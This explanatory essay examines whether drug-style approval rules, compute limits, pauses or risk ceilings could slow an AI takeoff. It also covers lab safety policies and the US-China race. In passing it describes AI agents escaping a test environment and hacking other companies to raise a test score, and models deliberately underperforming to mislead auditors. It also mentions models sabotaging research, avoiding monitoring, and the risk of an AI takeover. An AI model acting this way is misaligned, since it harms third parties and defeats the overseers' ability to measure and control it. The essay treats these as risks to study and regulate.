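Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, has examined how well drug regulation would fit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's veto. Companies run the tests the regulator wants because they can't sell the product otherwise, and the regulator needs the results to use its veto sensibly. Most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the decision, as the drug record also suggests.

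Some features of AI suit this kind of regulation. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so a regulator would know whom to watch, and the training uses so much computing power that data centres could report it. Drug companies try to stay on good terms with the FDA because their future profits depend on drugs they have yet to submit. AI companies replace their models every few months, so they would have at least as much reason to stay on good terms with a regulator. Countries with looser rules also sometimes tighten them. European regulators once asked for less evidence about drugs than the FDA did, but later moved towards its standards.

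An AI product is harder to define than a drug, which is the same molecule in the first trial and in the pharmacy. Developers and customers keep changing an AI model, by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and any change could make it more dangerous. Requiring approval for every altered version would give the regulator too many to examine properly, but requiring it for none would let dangerous changes escape review. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same analysis, adds that the number of products could grow explosively once models can create other models. In a takeoff, this would happen when examiners had the least time for each product.

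Regulators also know much less about what could go wrong with AI than with drugs. When a drug damages the liver, doctors can measure the damage and count how often it occurs among thousands of patients. There is no established list of harms from AI, and no way to estimate how likely each one is. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but testers mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

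Carpenter suggests that experts could begin by describing in detail the harms AI might cause but hasn't yet, which he calls "speculative pathology". Pharmacologists did something similar when they described how substances poison animals and people, long before they could calculate the risks. Carpenter also warns regulators not to impose the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

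The third difficulty is that AI can do harm before anyone releases it. A failed drug on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves can copy an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs, or to operate the data centres where they train and store such models. This approval would act as a development check.

Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. Close supervision can also require many people. In banking, American government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

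Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they think regulators could learn what to measure from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements. But a two-year takeoff would leave little time to learn. They also concede that gradual learning is a poor strategy against the most severe risks, because society might not recover from the first failure.

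### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may advance faster than people can understand or control. Society may then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools, so that countries could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research if they had to.

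The statement is a request to prepare for a slowdown and would not slow anything by itself. It contains no call for a pause, no speed limit and no guidance on when to use the tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks this is why so many people could sign. Someone who considers a slowdown premature can still want the option. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objects that the wording is too soft because phrases such as "emerging risks" could refer to today's security problems or to the replacement of humanity.

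The statement reached 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. A first-day count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had signed. The statement is therefore good evidence that senior researchers take a fast takeoff seriously, but weak evidence of what most employees think. The US government has so far shown little interest in slowing down. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

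### A temporary pause

In August 2026, about a week after the statement, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the United States to pace AI development on its own. It believes the government could start with hardly any preparation. All four would rely for enforcement mainly on outside auditors with extensive access to the companies, similar to what METR has at Anthropic.

The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computers only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any spare machines idle. An auditor would then have little to interpret, since any training would be a violation. The ban would also stop safety research that needs the companies' own computers. The group would like to exempt this research but thinks that would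 make the ban harder to enforce.

The value of a pause depends on its timing, even though it adds the same number of months whenever it happens. In the takeoff of eight generations, a complete six-month pause after the fourth would more than double the time left before the takeoff ends. If the same pause came a year earlier, people would spend it with weaker systems, which are less useful for safety research and for learning about the dangerous ones. Companies could also make up some of the lost time once the pause ended.

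### Minimum shares of computing power

A longer-lasting rule would let research on making models more capable continue, but with much less computing power. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would keep most of their revenue, so the rule would be easier to sustain than a pause.

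The requirement to publish is meant to keep companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research. Much research improves both, and a company knows far better than a regulator which of the two it is mainly doing. If it must publish the results and most of the code, it has little reason to mislabel the research, because it would be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of published safety experiments, which would make those experiments less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent for safety and raise it to 25 percent once the details worked.

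A company could evade the minimum for customers by selling computing power to an outside firm, having that firm use it to generate training data, and buying the data back. It could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The proposal would forbid both. Auditors would measure how capable the newest internal models were and adjust the shares if progress was too fast, so a company would have a reason to make its models perform badly on purpose. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the models on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research.

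To model the effects, the AI Futures Project assumed that the rule begins when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. It also assumed that published safety research contributes as much to capabilities as another 5 percent of computing power would. The company would then have the equivalent of 10 percent of its computing power for capabilities research.

How much this slows a takeoff depends on how much computing power the company would otherwise have used for research. If it would have used half, the rule cuts research to a fifth of what it would have been. The takeoff would last five times as long if progress were proportional to research effort. If returns diminished, so that doubling the effort sped up progress by about 60 percent, it would last about three times as long. Both figures leave out the effect of having less computing power to train the models themselves, which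 would slow progress further.

The rule stretches every stage by the same factor. A factor of about three would lengthen the eight-generation takeoff from 19 months to 58, but 32 of the 39 extra months would fall in the first four generations. This early concentration of the delay is the AI Futures Project's main objection to its own proposal. A regulator could reduce the problem by tightening the shares as models improve, if capability measurements are good enough.

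### Only older models for AI research

Another proposal would let companies use a model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still sell newer models, so customers would get them before the companies' own researchers could use them, the reverse of the usual order. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

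The AI Futures Project's plan recommends that the government choose between this rule and a minimum share for customers. The government could still require a minimum share for published safety research.

Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with practice. Ideally it would exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but companies could exploit the exemptions. A company might also give an old model better tools or more time to think without changing its training date. Carpenter's difficulty with defining the product would then apply here too, because the model would still count as old but be a much better researcher than it had been nine months before.

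The table applies the proposals to the eight-generation takeoff. For the age rule, it assumes that companies keep working with the newest model they may use, that each model takes the same time for every step, and that earlier generations followed the same pattern.

| Rule | First four generations | Last four generations | Whole takeoff | Last gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 4 months | 19 months | 0.5 months |
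| Six-month pause after the fourth generation | 15 months | 10 months | 25 months | 0.5 months |
| A fifth of the computing power for research, with diminishing returns | 47 months | 11 months | 58 months | 1.5 months |
| Only models at least nine months old | 24 months | 9 months | 33 months | 1.8 months |

The age rule makes the first four generations take 1.6 times as long and the last four 2.6 times as long. By the final generation, it slows progress more than the cut in computing power does. In the AI Futures Project's more detailed model, progress under the age rule is also faster than under the minimum shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones.

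The age rule also adapts to the speed of the takeoff. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one and the rule has little effect. If they improve quickly, researchers must use far weaker models than the newest ones. People who doubt a fast takeoff therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. Unlike a three-month development check, it sets no minimum time between generations. A company could use one old model to build several new ones in quick succession, and nobody would have to examine any of them.

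### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would directly limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. Several independent assessors would estimate that risk over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum for the weighted average of their estimates, such as 1 percent a month. The assessors would have to judge the company's plans as well as its present models, because finding a fault afterwards doesn't help if the failure is irreversible.

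A company near the limit could slow down, stop using a suspicious model, add monitoring, or switch to a less efficient but more understandable design. When the risk was low, it could work as fast as it liked. Most of the delay would therefore fall on the most dangerous generations of models, though nobody could set its length in advance.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the idea with a takeoff that, at full speed, would take a year and a half to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In this example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent with the checks, while the United States stays ahead of China. Both percentages are illustrative judgements, and the AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. Soares describes experts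 as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent.

The example has three leading companies, each with a calculated average risk limit of roughly 1 percent a month. If the risks are independent, the total is about 42 percent over 18 months. If the checks stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, and keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly limit closer to 0.6 percent. A monthly limit can therefore allow more total risk as it slows the takeoff, unless regulators lower it.

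Even the lower figure is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that the FAA allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Converted to an hourly rate, one percent a month is about 14,000 times higher, and the outcome would be much worse. The group nevertheless thinks companies might find one percent a month extremely difficult to meet.

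The assessors would also have far less evidence than the FDA has about a drug. Moderna could count infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, but nobody has observed an AI takeover. An assessor needs about 300 comparable trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that something fails less than 1 percent of the time, and a takeoff happens only once. Assessors could measure parts of the problem, such as how often a model tries to avoid monitoring, but would have to use judgement to turn the results into a probability of catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to FDA-style approval for AI.

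Relying on judgement also makes the rule easier to abuse. Companies would press assessors to lower their estimates, and a poorly run system could displace simpler rules that are harder to manipulate. A government could use a biased assessment to punish a company it disliked, which the Center for American Progress fears could happen under the present review. Minimum shares of computing power apply to every company equally, so favouritism would be easier to spot. The risk ceiling could impose delay where it is most useful, but it relies on the least certain measurements of the four proposals. A fixed waiting period is cruder, but an auditor can verify it by checking the dates in a company's records.

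### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project designed these rules as a substitute for an international agreement, or a step towards one. It estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so on its own, because Chinese companies would catch up. The cut in computing power would add 39 months, so the government would have to loosen the shares partway through or persuade China to adopt similar limits.

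The group's earlier proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes such an agreement. The agreement could provide years, possibly decades, to develop better risk assessments. Companies would have to make all their AI research public, so that each country could see what the other was working on and nobody would gain much by advancing capabilities in secret. Engineers would modify data centres so they could run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres.

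During a long agreement, countries would accumulate computing power that they weren't using to develop AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn it all to research at once and set off a very fast takeoff. *Plan A* therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side would gain from a collapse. The inspection technology would also take time to develop. If governments needed an agreement before it was ready, each side might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, because neither could otherwise verify how the other was using its chips.

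## Competition between AI companies and between countries

A company that waits three months for a safety check loses little if its rivals have to wait too. If they don't, they can use those months to catch up, and the company and its government will both want to shorten or drop the check. No American law has yet imposed such a wait on AI research, so the best evidence of how companies would react is in their own safety policies, some of which specify what the company will do if a competitor is less careful.

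### Promises about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the risks have been sufficiently reduced. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI itself judges whether its models meet these requirements.

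Under an exception in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay "more protective", which seems to mean more protective than the other developer's.

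Fortune (2025) reported that a rival's release could now justify releasing a model with "critical risk", whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". OpenAI's own wording is stricter, since some safeguards would remain, but nobody outside the company decides whether the conditions hold. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

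The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) was much firmer. The company committed to stop making its models more capable, or to delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The policy allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments.

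Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception. In May 2025, Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause training if the required security was not ready. But the policy also allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

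OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses both judge a company by how much it adds to risks that others have already created. Suppose one careless release gives terrorists a 10 percent chance of building a weapon, and a second, similar model raises the chance to 11 percent. The second company can truthfully claim that it added only one percentage point, although it would have added ten if it had released its model first. A third company can make the same claim. Standards could then fall close to those of the least careful developer, even if all the others preferred stricter ones.

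### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

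The change had other causes besides competition. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such studies end. Some of the planned safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes the highest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

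Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay when careless rivals are close behind, which is when a takeoff would probably be most dangerous.

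Anthropic has since softened this a little. In April it added that it might consider pausing in other situations, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) said the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Neither revision requires the company to pause.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if others were lax, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They worry that the eleven other companies with similar policies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic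 broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless.

The original commitment lasted 29 months, longer than the 19-month takeoff in the earlier example. But it never forced Anthropic to pause, and the company described the cost of the safeguards it adopted as reasonable. Anthropic has kept those safeguards but dropped its promises about more capable models, where compliance would have been far more expensive. One company's history is weak evidence, but it suggests that companies would be most likely to drop a voluntary check shortly before it caused a long delay.

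### Delays that did happen

Companies have sometimes held back despite competition. Anthropic delayed Claude Mythos by at least four months, though only its public release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a security test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios doesn't say how long the pause lasted, so the case tells us little about how much delay a company would accept. It does show that a leading company will pause training without being sure that its rivals will, at least after a visible failure of its own.

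The government briefly restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that summer. Because the restrictions affected two close competitors within a month of each other, they limited what either company could gain while the other waited.

Companies could protect themselves by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of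 antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered its question about an exemption opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement between companies to slow down. But even an unsuccessful antitrust suit could make executives more cautious about discussing a slowdown, which they would have to do in detail to carry one out. A mandatory check would largely avoid this problem, because companies can obey the same law without agreeing on anything with each other.

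### The American lead over China

An American law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at about four to eight months, but it also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

The second figure is larger because Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying. They train their models on the outputs of American models (called distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, Chinese companies would soon run out of new things to copy and would have to make the remaining advances themselves. The two estimates imply that they would then progress at between one-third and two-thirds of the speed at which the Americans had made the same advances.

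A simple calculation extends this to a partial slowdown. Suppose the American lead is six months, and Chinese companies match the American pace when American companies go at full speed but would manage only half that pace with nothing to copy. If the Americans dropped to half speed, the Chinese might go at three-quarters. They would then gain a quarter of a month every month and catch up in two years. By that time the Americans would be a year behind where they could have been, the same as if they had halted for a year. On these assumptions, the United States can delay by a total of about twelve months before China catches up, however it spreads out the delay.

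Three-month development checks on all eight generations in the earlier example would add 24 months, twice the twelve-month lead. If the checks began with the first generation, the lead would be gone after the fourth. If the government checked only the last four generations, the lead would be just long enough to cover the delay. One-month checks on every generation would use only eight months of the lead.

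These figures describe the race at its present pace, and a takeoff could change them in either direction. The country that starts to accelerate first may pull away. In the example, a six-month lead amounts to one generation at the start of the takeoff and five at the end. But Chinese companies would have AI researchers too, and the theft of one advanced model could erase the lead. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state. If they raced to superhuman AI now, China might obtain it almost immediately. A slowdown that gave them time to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most.

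The group also expects that the United States could speed up again if China came close, and suggests relaxing the limits on risk in that case. This option makes an American check easier to introduce but less likely to last. To use it, the government would have to know how advanced China's unreleased models are.

Other estimates of the gap are hard to compare with these. Abiri reports that the difference in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising, and the figure predates the models of 2026. Comparisons based on released models also leave out those that companies haven't released. Abiri concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for a lead that will vanish within months. But the small gap also supports the opposite argument, because a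 country that is barely ahead could lose its lead while waiting for a long safety check.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Axios called the AI companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith argues that AI may be different because the winner could die too.

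He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. From one country's perspective, building it alone carries a 50 percent chance of human extinction and a 50 percent chance of leading the world afterwards. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent and power ends up somewhere between the two. The country should rush if its rival will, because that lowers the risk and improves its position. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points in return for more power, which could easily be a bad trade.

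A country's best choice depends on how much it values each outcome. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world led by its rival at 0.5, a shared order at 0.75 and a world it leads at 1. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average value to the country of each combination of choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
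| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. With these values, the country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 46 percent likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore prevent a race, even without penalties, by making each side more confident that the other will hold back.

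Predictions that a rival will not pause can also be self-fulfilling. The Treasury secretary said that the United States could not pause because China would not. If Chinese leaders predict the same of the United States, both countries will race, even if each would have paused had the other done so.

The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the country believes that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. If it values a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11, and a shared order at halfway between that value and 1, it does better by rushing whatever the rival does. The race also becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the country doubts that waiting would help much. If mutual restraint lowered the risk only to 40 percent, it would be worth 0.45 to the country in the table, which is less than the 0.5 from rushing alone but more than the 0.35 from a race.

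A government that doesn't believe in the danger at all is a harder case because, as Carlsmith notes, it would rush whatever its rival did and might not even want an agreement. The incentives to hold back could also be stronger than the table shows. If both countries built superintelligence and the risks of their safety efforts failing were independent, humanity would have only a 20 percent chance of surviving both. Even with a shared order afterwards, that outcome would be worth 0.15 to the country, so it would do better to hold back even if its rival rushed.

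Carlsmith's percentages are illustrations, and he doesn't claim that the real incentives favour restraint. His argument weakens the claim that rivals will always defeat a safety rule, but it isn't a reason to expect them to cooperate. He also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a company that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind may prefer to race even when its government would rather wait.

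### Why regulation might not hold for decades

Erdil and Besiroglu are more doubtful about regulation. They think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent in a year. But they consider whether regulation could last several decades, and it would have to last only a few years to check a takeoff. Each step of their argument therefore needs to be tested against that shorter period.

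AI that could replace most human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude, giving governments a strong reason to allow it and companies a strong reason to get round any ban. A short delay would sacrifice much less than a permanent ban, but still a great deal. If output grew by 3 percent a year instead of 30 percent for two years, it would end up 37 percent lower. Most of the growth would still come later, but patients with fatal illnesses might not live to benefit from it, and AIDS activists showed how effectively such patients can campaign.

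Erdil and Besiroglu also expect governments to coordinate imperfectly because AI has military value. A single country that refuses to join can cause a ban meant to last for decades to fail. A temporary check can still work until that country catches up, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take about a year even for China, the closest rival. A delay of several years would therefore need China's cooperation.

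Erdil and Besiroglu's strongest point against a long ban is that AI keeps getting cheaper to build. They cite two estimates from computer vision, one that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every nine months and another that it halves every sixteen. At the faster rate, developers would need about one-sixth as much after two years and one hundred-millionth as much after twenty. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further. Regulators who now have to watch a few huge data centres would eventually have to watch almost everyone. They also note that the human brain shows how little energy and data intelligence can require in principle.

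This is a much smaller problem over two years, but a takeoff could speed up the progress that causes it. The eight generations in the earlier example contain about four years of progress at the starting pace. At the faster rate, that is enough to cut the computing power required about fortyfold. If those improvements leaked, many more developers could build dangerous models, and regulators would have to keep lowering any limit on the size of training runs.

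Erdil and Besiroglu find no compelling evidence that governments could have done more than delay the technologies behind earlier leaps in output, such as those of the Industrial Revolution. A check on an AI takeoff is only meant to delay it, but Britain's export ban may not have achieved even a delay.

Erdil and Besiroglu also name some advantages for regulators. Large training runs are hard to hide, and strict copyright rulings could limit the data available. Large, visible failures might also frighten people into action. OpenAI's breach seems to have had this effect on Altman, who said afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore accept that regulation may delay the economic impact of AI, which is compatible with a check that stretches a two-year takeoff to three or four years. But the incentives they describe would be strongest during the takeoff,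 when a few months' advantage could be worth more than at any time before.

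## From the industry evidence to an estimate for AI

If an alignment check slowed AI as much as approval rules seem to have slowed drugs and medical devices, a takeoff would last roughly twice as long. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Strict approval rules cut the rate of new products in other industries by half or more.
2. An alignment check would slow AI development in the same way.
3. The check would cover the models that companies use in their own research.
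4. The check would stay in force for the whole takeoff.

Evidence from other industries mainly supports the first premise. Whether the other premises hold depends on how AI companies work, how legislators write the law and what rival countries do.

### How much approval rules slowed other industries

The findings on drugs, devices and crops each convert to a slowdown factor in one step. For drugs, the factor is Peltzman's forecast of 41 new drugs a year divided by the actual 16; *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* gives both figures. For devices, it is one plus the increase Rogers found after the FDA relaxed its rules, which was 140 percent for patents and 315 percent for submissions. For crops, it is 1/(1 − s), where s is regulation's share of development time, provided no other work happens during that time.

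The table applies these factors to takeoffs that would last 12 and 18 months at full speed. The 18-month case matches the AI Futures Project's example. The results illustrate what would happen if all four premises held. The figures in months are calculated from unrounded factors.

| Evidence | Calculation | Slowdown factor | 12-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, compared with Peltzman's forecast | 41 / 16 | 2.6 | 31 months | 46 months |
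| New drugs, compared with Britain | Cost per drug up 1.8 to 2.3 times, on a fixed budget | 1.8–2.3 | 22–28 months | 32–41 months |
| Device patents | 1 + 1.40 | 2.4 | 29 months | 43 months |
| Device submissions | 1 + 3.15 | 4.2 | 50 months | 75 months |
| Engineered crops, 2022 survey | 1 / (1 − 0.511) | 2.0 | 25 months | 37 months |

Averaging these factors would be meaningless because they compare different things. Peltzman compared the 1962 rules with an older law that already required proof of safety. Rogers compared Class III rules with Class II rules, and only for established kinds of device. The crop figure compares strict approval requirements with none, for the few traits that reached the market.

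Some of the factors also measure output and others measure time, and the time per product matters more in a takeoff. The drug record allows a rough estimate of the effect on time. In Grabowski and colleagues' figures, the time from first spending to sale rose from 30 months to 96, and longer FDA review accounted for 20 of the extra months. The law multiplied development time by 1.7 if it caused only the longer review, and by 3.2 if it caused the whole increase.

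A range of 1.8 to 2.6 covers both drug estimates, the device patents and the main crop figure. It leaves out the 4.2 for device submissions, because some of that jump probably came from products that companies had already developed and shelved. The low end means a 44 percent cut in the rate of new products, so "about half" describes the evidence fairly and "half or more" slightly overstates it.

### Whether a check would slow AI in the same way

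Approval rules slow an industry partly because tests take time and partly because the expense deters companies from starting projects. The expense should deter the leading AI developers much less, because they are few and rich. Among the device makers with the most FDA experience, submissions rose by only about 50 percent when the rules loosened. Small newcomers accounted for much of the larger rise across the industry. AI developers would also be new to an approval regime, but they could afford to learn how to comply with it.

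Safety testing also costs these companies little compared with training. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander supposes that a company spends $25 million on safety testing and $25 billion to $75 billion on training its next major model, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay matter more than the money, and suggested 1 percent. He allows perhaps another 1 percent for rules that campaigners may ask for next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

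That implies a slowdown factor of no more than about 1.02. Alexander also treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as worth one to two years. On that scale, a 2 percent increase in cost would set a company back by three to six days. In response to Strange Loop Canon's rebuttal, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he said that the monetary cost alone was 0.1 or 0.2 percent and that he had already multiplied that figure by ten to cover the other burdens.

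His estimate is much lower than the industrial range mainly because he was considering different rules. The bills he discusses require companies to test their models and disclose the results, but not to wait for permission. A mandatory wait could delay a company by three months while costing it very little money.

Approval could be slower for AI than for drugs because nobody has an accepted test of alignment, whereas a drug trial has an agreed measure of success and a planned end. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a series of safety tests that are good at identifying terrible systems but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent risk. If regulators insisted on better evidence, companies might have to wait for researchers to invent a way to produce it.

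How long that would take depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative risk figures to show how much this productivity matters. To keep the final model under a ceiling on monthly risk, safety research must reduce that model's risk by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17 months.

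If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the 17 months would become 34, and an 18-month takeoff would slow by a factor of at least 1.9. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the factor would be at least 3.8. These are minimums because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the models.

Novelty could also add time. Stern found that the first device of its kind spent 34 percent longer in the approval process than later ones. In a takeoff, every model might be the first of its kind, so a check that takes three months for a familiar system would take four. Guidelines based on one generation might also be out of date for the next.

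Other differences would make AI approval faster. Human trials take up about 70 percent of a typical drug's development time, much of it spent recruiting patients and waiting for their health to change. An AI developer can test thousands of copies of a model at once and automate much of the testing. It can also keep building the next model during the review, which halved the delay in the example with eight generations.

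Companies would also accumulate computing power while they waited. Gan assumes it doubles every six months whether or not research continues. By his equations, a twelve-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff would postpone the end by only about five months, if the company then put half of its computing power into research, as usual. The same pause around month 15, when capability is halfway to its final level, would postpone the end by nearly eleven months. Growth in computing power would offset less of the delay if a pause scared off investors and companies bought fewer chips.

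Approval rules may also have eliminated mostly marginal products, whose loss would hardly slow a takeoff. Companies introduced about 2.6 times as many new drugs a year in 1951–62 as in 1963–70, but only 1.3 to 1.5 times as many important ones, according to four lists the FDA drew up between 1971 and 1974. The lists are poor evidence, since the FDA was defending its record and the lists disagree widely, with one naming 21 important drugs for 1959 and another naming four. Even so, the ratios may overstate the law's effect on important drugs, because they include any decline that would have happened without it.

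These differences widen the range without clearly moving its centre. A routine check on a few well-funded companies might slow AI by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5, while a check that no model can pass would stop progress until somebody solved the problem. The industrial range of 1.8 to 2.6 is a reasonable guess for a demanding check that developers can pass with effort.

### Whether the check would cover internal research

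A safety check required only before release, however strict, would barely lengthen the takeoff inside an AI company, because the company could still use unreleased models to develop their successors. As of December 2026, American rules don't require a company to pass a check before it uses a model for research, so the argument that safety requirements would slow a takeoff fails under present law.

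Legislators could change that. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that policymakers consider conditions on continued development as well as deployment. One option, a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, would set the slowdown factor directly. If a company could make four years' worth of ordinary progress in one year and the law allowed only two, the factor would be 2, regardless of how much drug development slowed after 1962. But regulators would have to measure capabilities reliably, and METR's researchers think the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

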